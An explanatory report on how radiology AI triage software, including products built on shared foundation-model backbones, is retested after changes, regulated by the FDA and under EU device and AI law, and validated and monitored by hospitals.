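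| New backbone | Rib fractures | Every product that adopts it | A test set for each finding, checked against the new pretraining data |

Changing only the threshold leaves each scan's score the same, so the company can recalculate sensitivity and specificity from stored scores without running the software again. It should choose the new threshold on separate tuning data, since picking the value that looks best on the test scans would inflate the result. Aidoc's 2024 rib fracture summary already includes results for four extra thresholds. A threshold far outside the tested range could change clinical performance enough to require a new 510(k).

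Changing the threshold for one finding does not affect the other products on the backbone. But if the product detects many findings, it should also be tested for how often it flags a clean scan for any of them, which retesting the changed finding alone would not show. In Aidoc's eleven-finding program, abscesses had a false-flag rate of 4.3%. If a new threshold raised it to 10%, the share of clean scans with at least one false flag would rise from about 24% to 28%, assuming independent errors.

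Retraining the small network on new fine-tuning data can change any of its weights, so the company repeats the rib fracture test. It first has to confirm that no patient in the new training data is also in the test set. If it retrained because the software did badly on a new make of scanner, it needs test scans from that make as well as from the old ones.

For the second company, the amount of retesting depends on what it retrained. If the backbone is frozen and each product has its own output layer, retraining on new rib fracture data changes only the rib fracture layer. Comparing hashes of the backbone's weights from before and after can confirm that the backbone is unchanged. If each product has its own fully fine-tuned copy of the model, retraining one also leaves the others unchanged. But if one network produces all eleven answers and the company updates all its weights, training on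 better labels for appendicitis could make the software worse at finding kidney stones, so all eleven findings need to be retested.

Meeting the original goals again is weak evidence that nothing got worse. If retraining lowered the true sensitivity of Aidoc's rib fracture software from 95% to 90%, it would still meet the sensitivity goal in a test like the one in 2024 about three times in four. The FDA's guidance includes an example of a stricter method, in which the maker has to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than a set margin. When both versions read the same scans, the number of positive scans needed is roughly

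n = 7.85 × d / m²,

where d is the share of positive scans on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. The constant gives an equally good new version an 80% chance of passing, using a 95% confidence interval. If the versions disagree on 6% of positives, ruling out a loss of five percentage points takes about 190 positive scans, and ruling out a loss of three points takes about 520.

If the first company replaces the ImageNet backbone it started from, it has a new model but still only one finding to test.

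The second company's old output layers will not work on the new backbone, because the numbers in its embedding represent different features. Each product needs new fine-tuning, a new threshold and a new test. The company also has to search the new pretraining data for every product's test patients, because scans that were not in the old pretraining data may be in the new set, particularly if the backbone's developer has since bought more hospital archives.

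Testing many findings also makes it likely that at least one test will fail by chance. Suppose the company has 17 findings on one backbone, as many as Aidoc's four products flag between them, and the new backbone is exactly as good as the old one for each finding. If each test has an 80% chance of confirming this and the results are independent, all 17 tests will succeed only about 2% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, the company would need about 420 positive scans per finding instead of 190. It could also keep the old backbone for any finding that fails, but it would then have to maintain both.

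A change plan might cover a new backbone, since the FDA allows changes to a network's architecture if the maker justifies each one. But the plan has to be specific, and "replace the backbone when a better one appears" is too vague. The company could more plausibly name the next release of its current backbone and set conditions for that release's pretraining data and accuracy. It would also need a plan for each product. The impact assessment covers one device and its functions, so a company with two separately cleared products on the same backbone could complete both assessments without considering a fault that affects both.

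### What a locked backbone does

A locked backbone's weights do not change while it is in use, so a scan processed twice should get the same embedding, and work on one product cannot alter another that shares the backbone unnoticed. An auditor who finds an error can reproduce it later, if the maker has kept that version.

Even with the weights locked, a device maker can change the output layer, the threshold or the way the software prepares images. The FDA also warns that an operating system upgrade may have unintended effects on a device's code. The device maker can check for these effects by running a fixed set of scans before and after each release and comparing the scores. If a supplier hosts the backbone on its own servers, the device maker should have a contract that specifies the version and forbids unannounced changes, or run the same check itself.

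A locked model keeps any fault it had at the start, and it can become less accurate as patients or scanners change. The RSNA argues that the inability to make controlled updates may therefore increase clinical risk. Only monitoring in the hospital, which a later section covers, can show that accuracy has fallen. Locking helps an auditor by making changes visible and deliberate, but someone still has to decide when to update the model.

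### The Harrison.ai petition

A change plan lets a company modify a device the FDA has already reviewed. Harrison.ai wanted companies to be able to add new devices based on an earlier clearance. It petitioned for this on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

The petition covered four classes of radiology software: programs that diagnose possible cancers, medical image analysers, triage programs, and programs that both detect and diagnose. Under the terms the FDA set out in the Federal Register (2025), a company would have needed an earlier triage clearance to add a triage device. For the other three classes, a clearance in any one of them would have been enough. A company with one cleared fracture detector could therefore have started selling software that scores breast lesions for cancer without a new 510(k).

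In return, the company would have accepted new controls after launch. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), it would have had to monitor performance, let hospitals export the results and put the instructions inside the software. It could have sold the device only to sites that train their users, and the main users would have had to be able to read the images without the device. The existing rules on testing and quality systems would still have applied, but the FDA would no longer have reviewed the test results before sale.

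Harrison.ai's legal argument was that the rules for the three detection and diagnosis classes were "largely aligned" and that the FDA had granted a partial exemption in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the requested exemption could have given companies more freedom to choose test methods.

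Harrison.ai's practical case was about access. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the refusal, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and puts AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at around 1%. The company's nine US clearances cover 13 findings. It argues that a system covering more than 100, of the kind radiologists use in other countries, could catch disease earlier where X-rays wait a long time to be read. These figures come from a company that wants to sell more software, but if each finding needs its own evidence, the burden on a broad model is real. The figures show how a delay might harm patients if the additional findings are accurate, which a premarket test would have to establish.

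### What the radiologists' societies said

The American College of Radiology asked its members for their views and proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. Many members doubted that one clearance proved a company's quality system was sound for other body parts and types of scan. They also worried that hospitals would have to do the checking without pay, which a large teaching hospital might manage but a small practice probably could not.

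The College wanted exempted products to report to an independent national registry and to be sold only to sites that had agreed to take part. It runs such a registry and named it as an example, so it had an interest in the proposal. It also pointed out that exempted devices would have no public 510(k) summary and asked for a public model card instead. Losing the summaries would matter a great deal to outside auditors, because without them nobody outside Aidoc and the FDA could have compared the three rib fracture versions or noticed that two were probably tested on the same scans.

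The College's position was close to Harrison.ai's on one point. It said the FDA could consider relying on standalone tests instead of reader studies if use of these devices were limited to people qualified to read the images. Harrison.ai has since endorsed the same idea. Standalone testing would make products that cover many findings much cheaper to test, though it cannot show whether readers trust the software too much.

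The RSNA opposed the petition outright, arguing that a model's accuracy depends on its training data, the patients, the type of scan and the way a department works, so success with mammograms does little to predict success with lung nodules. The exemption would also have covered products with an entirely new architecture. Failures in this kind of software can go unnoticed, because the output for a missed finding looks the same as the output for a normal scan.

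The society wanted the FDA to strengthen change plans and make them compulsory. It asked for full version histories, long-term access to old versions, and a way for both radiologists and makers to report problems directly to the agency. It reasoned that a department may run several companies' products side by side, and no single maker can see how they interact. This concern applies equally to small networks and products built on a shared backbone.

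### The refusal

The FDA rejected the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026. By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the agency had not responded within 180 days. The final order followed on 17 September and kept all four classes under premarket review, according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language news report.

According to Carey, most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The FDA mainly argued that a 510(k) decision compares one device with one predicate. It does not certify the company's methods, and the company might not use the same methods next time. Much of the work is also specific to the task. A team that knows how to collect and label head scans with bleeding may not know which patients to include in a test of breast software, or how to define the right answer.

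The FDA also objected that each company would have judged the risk of its own device and written its own monitoring plan, which the agency would have had no way to evaluate. Monitoring can also come too late, because the true diagnosis may not be available until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis.

The FDA suggested that companies use change plans to achieve some of what the petition sought. Harrison.ai replied that plans do not solve its main problem, and the feeding tube example supports this claim. A company can use a plan to improve the detection of findings the FDA has already reviewed, but it generally cannot use one to expand from 13 findings to 100.

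The FDA found that it had put every submission under one product code on hold. The agency takes this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes, while Harrison.ai thinks it suggests that the requirements are badly matched to the technology. The FDA could help settle this by publishing how often a hold led a company to change its software, threshold or claim, and how often the company only supplied more paperwork. Harrison.ai similarly proposes that the agency track how often makers drop findings in response to its feedback.

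### Trust in a maker, a model or a device

Some evidence about a company carries over from one product to the next. For example, an inspector who has checked how the company separates training patients from test patients can use that finding when assessing its second device. The FDA already relies on the company when it authorises a change plan, because the company will run the later tests and judge the results itself. But the FDA first agrees to the change, the test and the pass mark. The petition would have extended that reliance to devices for which the FDA had agreed to none of these.

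Device makers that share a backbone can also reuse some evidence about it. The backbone's developer can document the pretraining data, the security of the weights and the known differences between scanners once for all of them. Accuracy results are harder to reuse. Aidoc's eleven-finding program missed far more obstructing kidney stones than spleen injuries, although one company built and tested it for both, and nobody could have predicted the kidney stone result from the spleen result.

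The FDA was therefore right to require a test for each new finding, whether the company builds on a small network or a foundation model. It could still make those tests cheaper. A company could have experts label one large set of scans for many findings, as a2z did for seven, and reuse the documents on its backbone in each submission. That would reduce the cost of a product that covers many findings, and the FDA would still have a measured error rate for each one it clears.

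## European rules on training data and bought-in models

A company that sells rib fracture software in the European Union must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation, which covers the device as a whole, and the AI Act, which adds duties specific to machine learning, including one on training data. The duty on training data is hardest to meet for companies that buy a backbone, because they may have no records of how the supplier trained it.

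### Reaching the European market

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

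The notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews its technical documentation. It may review the documentation for only a sample of products, according to a set of answers for device makers from the MDCG (2025), a group of representatives of the EU's member states. Before issuing a certificate, it has to review at least one representative device from each category of class IIa devices and from each narrower group of class IIb devices. A company with several similar triage programs could therefore get its certificate after a review of only one program's file, whereas the FDA would review a submission for each.

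Outsiders can also learn less about these devices in Europe than in the United States. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most European triage software has no public document like the summaries Aidoc wrote for the FDA.

The maker must also carry out a three-part clinical evaluation to show that the finding matters clinically, that the software detects it accurately, and that the output is useful for the intended patients in the intended setting. For rib fractures, the first part is easy, and the second resembles the FDA's standalone test. The third may require a new clinical study if existing data are not enough. MDCG expects the data to reflect the age, sex, ethnicity and location of the intended patients, and to reveal any groups for whom the model performs worse. The same requirements apply to small networks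 and adapted foundation models.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, an AI medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. Software that a hospital builds only for its own use generally does not need one. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply to a radiology department that fine-tunes an open backbone on its own scans, although MDCG plans further guidance on such software.

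The maker of a high-risk device has to document where its data came from, document how it prepared them, and check them for bias. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker describes the design, training and testing in a single technical file that serves both laws. The software must also log events automatically throughout its life. For a triage program, this could mean recording the software version and score for each scan. The maker also has to design the product so that people can understand its limits and intervene. A triage program that leaves every scan in the reading queue meets much of this requirement.

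These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. MDCG's answers predate the amendment and still give the 2027 date.

A device already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. MDCG had counted each unit separately, so copies sold after the deadline would have had to comply. But according to the preamble to the amendment, once the maker has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model as long as the design stays the same. Products intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This could cover much of what public hospitals buy, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

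The exemption favours old designs. A company that already sells a small rib fracture network can keep selling it without the data records the AI Act requires, even if its own records are sparse. If it rebuilds the product on a foundation model after August 2028, it will probably need the full set of required records.

By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on data and suppliers. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, had wanted lawmakers to move the AI requirements into the device regulations instead. The Commission proposed a similar change in December 2025, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July 2026 amendment made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.

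### Whether the data duty reaches pretraining

Suppose a company buys a backbone that the supplier pretrained on two million unlabelled CT scans, and fine-tunes it on 5,000 labelled ones. Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for "training, validation and testing data sets". It is not obvious whether the training data are only the 5,000 labelled scans or all 2,005,000.

The definition of training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable ..." supports the wider reading. Pretraining fits the backbone's weights, and if the company freezes the backbone, nearly all the weights in the finished product were fitted to the two million scans.

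Two main arguments support the narrower reading. First, the definition refers to training a system, which the Act elsewhere distinguishes from the models inside it, and the backbone existed before the company began to build its system. Second, the Act's list of contents for the technical file has a separate entry for pretrained tools from third parties. The entry covers how the maker used, integrated or modified those tools, which suggests that lawmakers expected less detail about the tools' data.

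The second argument is practical. Pretraining data are usually uncurated, as de Almeida and colleagues point out, and a supplier may have collected them for no particular task. Nobody could show that millions of everyday photographs are representative of injured patients. If Article 10 required such proof, it would also rule out small networks that start from ImageNet weights. However, the Act allows several data sets to meet the standard together, so the 5,000 labelled CTs could supply what the photographs lack. This answers much of the objection, but the company would still need records from its supplier.

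A notified body can demand full access to the training data where it needs this for its assessment. If the data fall short of the requirements, the maker has to retrain the model before applying again. If the shortfall were in the pretraining data of a bought-in backbone, the maker would have to persuade the supplier to repeat the pretraining, or start again with another backbone.

Official guidance does not settle the question. MDCG repeats the definition without addressing pretraining, and leaves the scope of the data duties to later Commission guidelines, to be followed by advice specific to medical devices. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. A European standard on data quality is also in preparation,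 but its scope is no more specific. It covers "any data, including training data", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

Lawyers and notified bodies have mostly kept to the official wording. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* describes training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, but does not apply this to a purchased model. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, expects its members to need access to "manufacturers' data sets" and sometimes to independent data for further testing. A supplier could argue that its pretraining data are not the manufacturer's.

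Some companies take the narrower view. BAUER GROUP's *Data Governance*, one firm's compliance manual, requires data governance only for the fine-tuning set when the firm adapts someone else's model. Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration*, a software vendor's guide, argues that a company building on a general-purpose model cannot meet Article 10 for the pretraining data because it cannot inspect them. Neither document has legal authority, and the difficulty of inspecting pretraining data does not show that Article 10 doesn't cover them.

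The wider reading fits the definition better. In practice, a notified body may well accept a description of the pretraining data and a check for bias, without proof that the data represent the intended patients. But even on the narrower reading, the company has to know something about pretraining, because the Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, which rules out testing on scans used in pretraining. The FDA's draft guidance leaves a similar gap, but the European definition gives an auditor a firmer basis for asking about overlap between pretraining and testing data.

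### When the base model has duties of its own

Suppliers of general-purpose AI models have duties under the AI Act whether or not anyone builds a medical device on their model. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Suppliers must give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of its training content. The summary became compulsory for new models in August 2025, while suppliers of older ones have until August 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. The 2026 amendment did not postpone these duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms.

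As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

An image-only medical backbone could easily fail both parts. For a transformer, a common design that processes an image as a series of small patches, the number of operations is roughly

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of patches processed.

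Suppose a developer trains a backbone with 300 million weights on 10 million images of 256 patches each, going through the collection 100 times. Training takes 6 × (3 × 10⁸) × (2.56 × 10¹¹), or about 4.6 × 10²⁰, floating-point operations, which is less than a two-hundredth of the threshold. Some pretraining methods process several versions of each image, but even ten times as much computation would fall well short. A much larger backbone could pass the threshold and still only turn images into embeddings, without generating text.

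The test is indicative, so the Commission could still classify an unusually versatile image model as general-purpose. A model that drafts radiology reports is more likely to be classified this way, because it generates language and its developer may have started from a large language model. A device maker that fine-tunes such a model would rarely become a supplier of a general-purpose model itself, because the Commission sets the threshold for fine-tuning at about a third of the computation used to train the original.

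Whether a product uses a generative or general-purpose model also affects who can assess it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, authorities approve notified bodies for particular technologies, which are identified by codes. One code covers machine learning systems that process images and video, and another covers generative systems and those based on general-purpose models. A rib fracture program built on an image-only backbone would therefore fall under the same code as a small network, while a report-drafting product would need a notified body approved for generative AI.

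### Getting records from the supplier

A device maker whose bought-in backbone is not a general-purpose model has to get records about it by contract. The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendment explicitly adds suppliers of an "AI model" to this rule and introduces fines for breaches. For large companies, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

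The Act does not list the records that a supplier has to provide. Because the agreement covers what the maker needs to comply, a supplier that prefers the narrower reading of Article 10 could argue that pretraining records are unnecessary. A careful buyer would name these records in the contract. If the supplier wants to keep them secret, an outside firm could inspect them. MDCG accepts that makers can use certified third parties to verify data governance. But a general certificate of good data management would not rule out overlap between the pretraining data and a particular product's test set.

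The rules leave the largest gap for open backbones. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty to make an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. An open image-only backbone is probably exempt, but a lawyer could argue otherwise because the amendment names AI models in the duty and not in the exemption. If the backbone is exempt, the device maker has to rely on whatever the developer published and is still responsible for its own file.

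Contracts should also cover data that the supplier later loses the right to use. Under European data protection law, training done before a patient withdraws consent does not become unlawful. But if the supplier collected the scans unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete the data or even the model. The European Data Protection Board confirmed this in a 2024 opinion and expects companies that deploy a model to check how its developer obtained the data. A device maker therefore needs prompt notice of any such order. It must also keep its technical file for ten years after the product goes on sale, possibly long after the supplier has deleted the scans.

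The amendment makes evidence about bias easier to obtain. Suppliers of AI models may now use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and they meet safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. They are not required to do this, but a device maker could ask for the results by patient group before choosing a backbone.

### The two files compared

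Suppose one company trains a small rib fracture network from random weights on 5,000 labelled CTs. A second fine-tunes a bought-in backbone on the same scans. Both companies make the same claim for their products and launch them after August 2028.

| Part of the file | Small network | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Name and version of the backbone, and how the company changed it |
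| Training data | Source, selection and labelling of the 5,000 CTs | The same, plus the two million pretraining CTs on the wider reading |
| Independence of the test | Test patients compared with training patients | Test patients also compared with the pretraining data |
| Supplier agreement | None for the model | Required, unless an exemption for open components applies |
| Clinical evaluation, logging and human oversight | Full requirements | The same requirements |

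The small network has the shorter file, which its maker can complete without outside help. If the maker had started from ImageNet weights, it would also have to describe those weights, and the wider reading of Article 10 would cover the ImageNet photographs. A company that pretrains its own backbone, as Aidoc did with CARE1, needs no supplier agreement for it. Such a company also has the weakest case for leaving the pretraining data out of the file, because it chose the data itself.

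## How hospitals test and monitor a model they cannot open

A hospital that buys a triage product normally does not see the maker's technical file, the model's weights, or its pretraining data. It can send scans to the software and examine the output. This shows within a few weeks how many false alarms the software raises, but the hospital may need years to learn how often the software misses an uncommon condition.

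RSNA told the FDA in February 2026 that many radiology practices find that models do not perform as expected on their own patients. Independent tests support this. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a July 2026 study, tested one chest X-ray product at several centres in two countries. The product's accuracy varied between centres, but the study's design could not show whether this was due to the patients, the machines or the image processing. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis of independent tests of commercial products, found a pooled sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 93%. Those products mostly detect spinal fractures, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 95% that Aidoc measured for rib fractures.

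In Europe, *ESR Essentials* advises hospitals to test products on local data even when they already carry the CE mark, the sign of European approval. In May 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a non-binding practice parameter for imaging AI that covers each step from choosing a product to withdrawing it.

### Questions before buying

In the practice parameter, the ACR encourages makers to give hospitals summaries of the training and test data, results for relevant patient groups, the scope of any change control plan, and the reasons the software rejects a scan. A hospital can ask any maker for this information.

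If the product contains a foundation model, the hospital also needs to know the backbone's name and version, when its pretraining ended, and which of the department's other products use it. The contract should require the maker to tell the hospital before installing a new backbone. REAL-FM, a checklist by Muneer and colleagues, pairs signs of hype with signs of real progress in areas such as data and clinical value. It can help a hospital organise its questions, but the hospital still needs to test the product.

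The hospital should also check whether it ever sold or shared its archive, because the backbone's developer may have used those scans for pretraining. It is safer to test the model on scans taken after pretraining ended, preferably from patients the hospital had not scanned before.

ACR's practice parameter gives hospitals little specific help with buying a cleared product built on a foundation model, such as Aidoc's K252970, which applies its model to eleven defined findings. ACR describes foundation models that produce a holistic output as unregulated and not on sale for patient care in the United States. It warns of drift, unpredictability and limited clinical validation in products built on foundation models, but sets out no separate tests for cleared ones.

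### Testing on past scans

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 CTs of the chest, abdomen or pelvis a year and is considering a product like K252970, which checks for eleven findings. The hospital has radiologists label past scans and runs the software on them, usually with the maker's help. ACR advises hospitals to agree on a pass mark beforehand and to include scans from different machines and protocols, but it does not set a minimum number of cases.

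Fifty positive scans per finding would be a modest target. If the software caught 45 of the 50, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. That result would let the hospital rule out a very poor product, but not tell software that misses one case in 20 from software that misses one in five.

The number of consecutive scans needed to find 50 positives is, on average, 50 divided by the prevalence.

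| Prevalence of the finding | Scans needed for 50 positives | Time needed at 10,000 scans a year | Positives in a three-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2,000 | 10 weeks | About 63 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 6 months | 25 |
| 0.2% | 25,000 | 2.5 years | 5 |

A short trial therefore cannot check how well a product that detects eleven findings performs on the rarer ones. If the software caught all five cases of the rarest finding, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 57% to 100%. Published local studies have the same problem with small groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that a mammography product caught 18 of 20 cancers in women with a biopsy clip (interval 70% to 97%) and 151 of 164 in the reference group (87% to 95%).

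A hospital can find positive cases faster by searching old reports for each condition. But this finds only the cases that a radiologist reported, so the test leaves out many subtle ones and probably overstates sensitivity. Older scans are also more likely to come from older scanners and to be in the pretraining data.

Radiologists would have to confirm about 550 positives for eleven findings, compared with 50 for a rib fracture product. The total would be the same for eleven small networks.

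False alarms are much easier to measure because most scans are negative. If the software wrongly flagged 4% of 2,000 negative scans for one finding, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.2% to 5.0%. The hospital should also count the scans falsely flagged for any finding, since that combined rate determines how much extra work false alarms create.

Some local tests are too small to be informative. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a trial of chest X-ray software. Before the trial, researchers tested the models on 1,092 past X-rays. Sensitivity ranged from 55% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 100% for pneumothorax. A live test of the model that detects individual findings then covered only 30 cases and showed "no statistically significant differences". Even if all 30 results had been correct, the model's error rate could still be about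 10%.

The hospital has to rely on the maker's results for findings it cannot test. It should tell its radiologists which findings these are, so they do not assume the local test covered all eleven.

### Silent running and thresholds

Next, the hospital runs the software on live scans but hides the results from clinicians. This shows whether the right scans reach the software, how many it rejects, and how quickly results come back. The hospital also collects radiology reports that the software has not influenced, which it cannot do for those patients once alerts appear on screen.

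Hospitals that review only flagged scans can learn how many alerts are correct, but not how many cases the software missed. Adding a sample of unflagged scans may reveal few of these missed cases. For example, if 2.5% of scans show a finding and the software catches 90% of those with a specificity of 95%, a radiologist who rereads 300 unflagged scans will find fewer than one missed case on average.

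Silent running is also the time to choose a threshold. In the reference group, the mammography product caught 81 of the 164 cancers when the radiologists counted only its "elevated" category as positive, and 151 when they lowered the threshold to include "intermediate". *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity and calibration often get worse at a new site even when sensitivity holds up fairly well, so a threshold that worked at the maker's test hospitals may raise too many false alarms elsewhere.

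*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, a framework from July 2026, recommends adjusting thresholds locally when needed, for foundation models as well as other vendor tools. A hospital that receives only alerts does not see the underlying scores, so it has to ask the maker to run the same scans at each permitted setting. With eleven findings and few positive scans for most of them, choosing the setting that performs best on local scans would often mean fitting the threshold to chance variation. The hospital would do better to set thresholds by the number of false alarms it can handle and depart from the maker's default only when it has good evidence.

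### Going live

Mayo Clinic, which has released 17 of its own imaging algorithms, starts with a limited rollout. Volunteer radiologists use the algorithm in their ordinary work, typically at one site first, before everyone gets access. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and the monitoring that follows.

The live stage tests whether the software helps, which accuracy figures cannot show. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham evaluated an Aidoc triage product on nearly 10,000 head CTs from 2021. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the product did not improve the radiologists' accuracy in detecting bleeds or the time they took to report them. The result applies to one hospital and an older version of the software, but testing sensitivity alone would not have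 revealed this lack of benefit.

Users also need information about the model they are using. On PACS-AI, an open platform that hospitals run themselves, every model must have a label before it can appear on a clinician's screen. The label gives the model's version, intended use, results by patient group, known failures and last retest. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* also describes how clinicians record whether they agree with each output and, if not, what the output should have been. For a purchased product, much of the information on the label must come from the maker, so an empty field at least shows the hospital which information it lacks.

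### Comparing alerts with radiology reports

Once a model is in use, the hospital rarely learns quickly whether an output was right. A biopsy or follow-up scan may take months, and many patients have neither. Most monitoring therefore treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer. Language models have made this much easier because they can read thousands of reports and record whether each mentions the finding.

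In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) assessed Viz.ai's haemorrhage detector by having nine language models read the reports for 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, of which 236 (14%) were too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language models had an AUC of only 0.78. The radiologists mostly checked cases where the language models and the detector disagreed, so this figure understates accuracy on ordinary reports. Some errors were easy to explain, such as counting a scalp bruise as a bleed inside the skull.

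Another group had better results with a GPT-4 model that read reports on 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices, all processed by Aidoc's haemorrhage detector. The group tested the language model on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. The group also reviewed the images and reports for 200 flagged scans by hand. Flanders and colleagues write that this review found one bleed that was mentioned in a report but that the language model had missed. The review could not reveal bleeds that the detector had missed, because it covered only scans the detector had flagged.

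Even a good language model can make the detector look much worse than it is. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The language model recognises 95% of the bleeds and wrongly reports a bleed in 2% of the other scans.

- It labels 475 real bleeds as positive, and the detector flags about 428 of them.
- It also labels 190 scans without a bleed as positive, and the detector flags about 10 of them.
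- The detector's apparent sensitivity is 438 / 665, or 66%.

The level is therefore unreliable, but a change over time can still be informative if the language model keeps making the same kinds of errors. A new report template or an updated language model could change those errors and make the detector appear faulty.

The radiologists in Flanders and colleagues' study could see the detector's result before they wrote their reports. If the software misses a bleed and a radiologist who trusts it overlooks the same bleed, the comparison records an agreement, a problem that no language model can fix. Rising agreement can therefore mean either that the software has improved or that radiologists have stopped questioning it.

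Having radiologists review the disagreements removes many of the labelling errors. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring*, which Aidoc summarises on its website, describes this approach for a pulmonary embolism detector on 11,999 CTs. The researchers defined drift as a disagreement rate that stayed above a 95% confidence interval, so one bad day would not trigger an investigation. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) covered 52,719 head CT reports from one year after labelling only 500 examinations by hand, using 400 reports to refine the language model's instructions and 100 to test them. A large department can manage that much labelling, but 100 reports are few for checking 36 subgroup labels.

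A product that covers eleven findings needs instructions and a check of this kind for each one. Body CT reports may not mention a condition that is absent, so the language model also has to mark a condition as negative when the report leaves it out.

### Flag rates, inputs and second opinions

A simpler method is to count how many scans the software processes and flags each week. Cook and colleagues plot run counts on control charts, which show the range expected from past variation. For two of Mayo's algorithms, the count fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to an MRI series, so the system no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in the technical architecture had disconnected the algorithm. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed either fault, because there were no outputs to score.

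Flag rates are much worse at revealing missed disease than at revealing extra false alarms. Suppose the software processes 200 scans a week, five of which have the finding, and its specificity is 95%. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the average number of flags would drop from about 14 a week to about 13, but chance alone commonly moves the weekly count by three or four. A doubling of false alarms would be far easier to see, although a busy trauma week can also raise the count.

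Hospitals can also watch for changes in the scans. Mayo's system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting moves outside its previous range, and staff use statistical tests to compare the distributions. This gives early warning, but a new scanner may not harm the model's performance, and a change in the patients may not show up in the scanner settings.

Mayo sets its limits from the data used to develop each algorithm. A hospital that buys an adapted foundation model doesn't have that data, and may not know which scanners the pretraining covered. It can instead use the scans from its silent run as a baseline. Comparing later scans with this baseline shows whether they have changed since the silent run, but not whether the model was trained on similar scans.

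*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how far to trust the answers of a product that nobody outside the company can open. The method runs a group of other models (five independent submodels, according to Stanford HAI) on the same scan and bases the estimate on the level of agreement. In a test on 2,919 head CTs, it sorted the product's outputs into confidence levels that called for different actions. The estimate is available immediately because the method needs no radiology report.

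Agreement is less reassuring if the extra models share the product's backbone. Someone also has to build and test these models for each finding. For a product that covers eleven findings, that could cost more than the product itself.

All these haemorrhage and embolism studies concern single-finding products. There seems to be no published, independent local validation of a cleared imaging product that its maker describes as built on a foundation model. The closest new evidence comes from Aidoc, which in November 2026 released results for First Read, its investigational report-drafting software. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and the reviewing radiologists did not know which reports involved the software. Blinding strengthens the study, but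 a hospital would still want to see the result repeated without the maker's involvement.

### Updates and withdrawal

A hospital can keep the scans it used for acceptance testing, rerun them after every update and compare the flags for each finding. A changed flag shows that the software or the image handling has changed, and the hospital can detect this without access to the model's weights.

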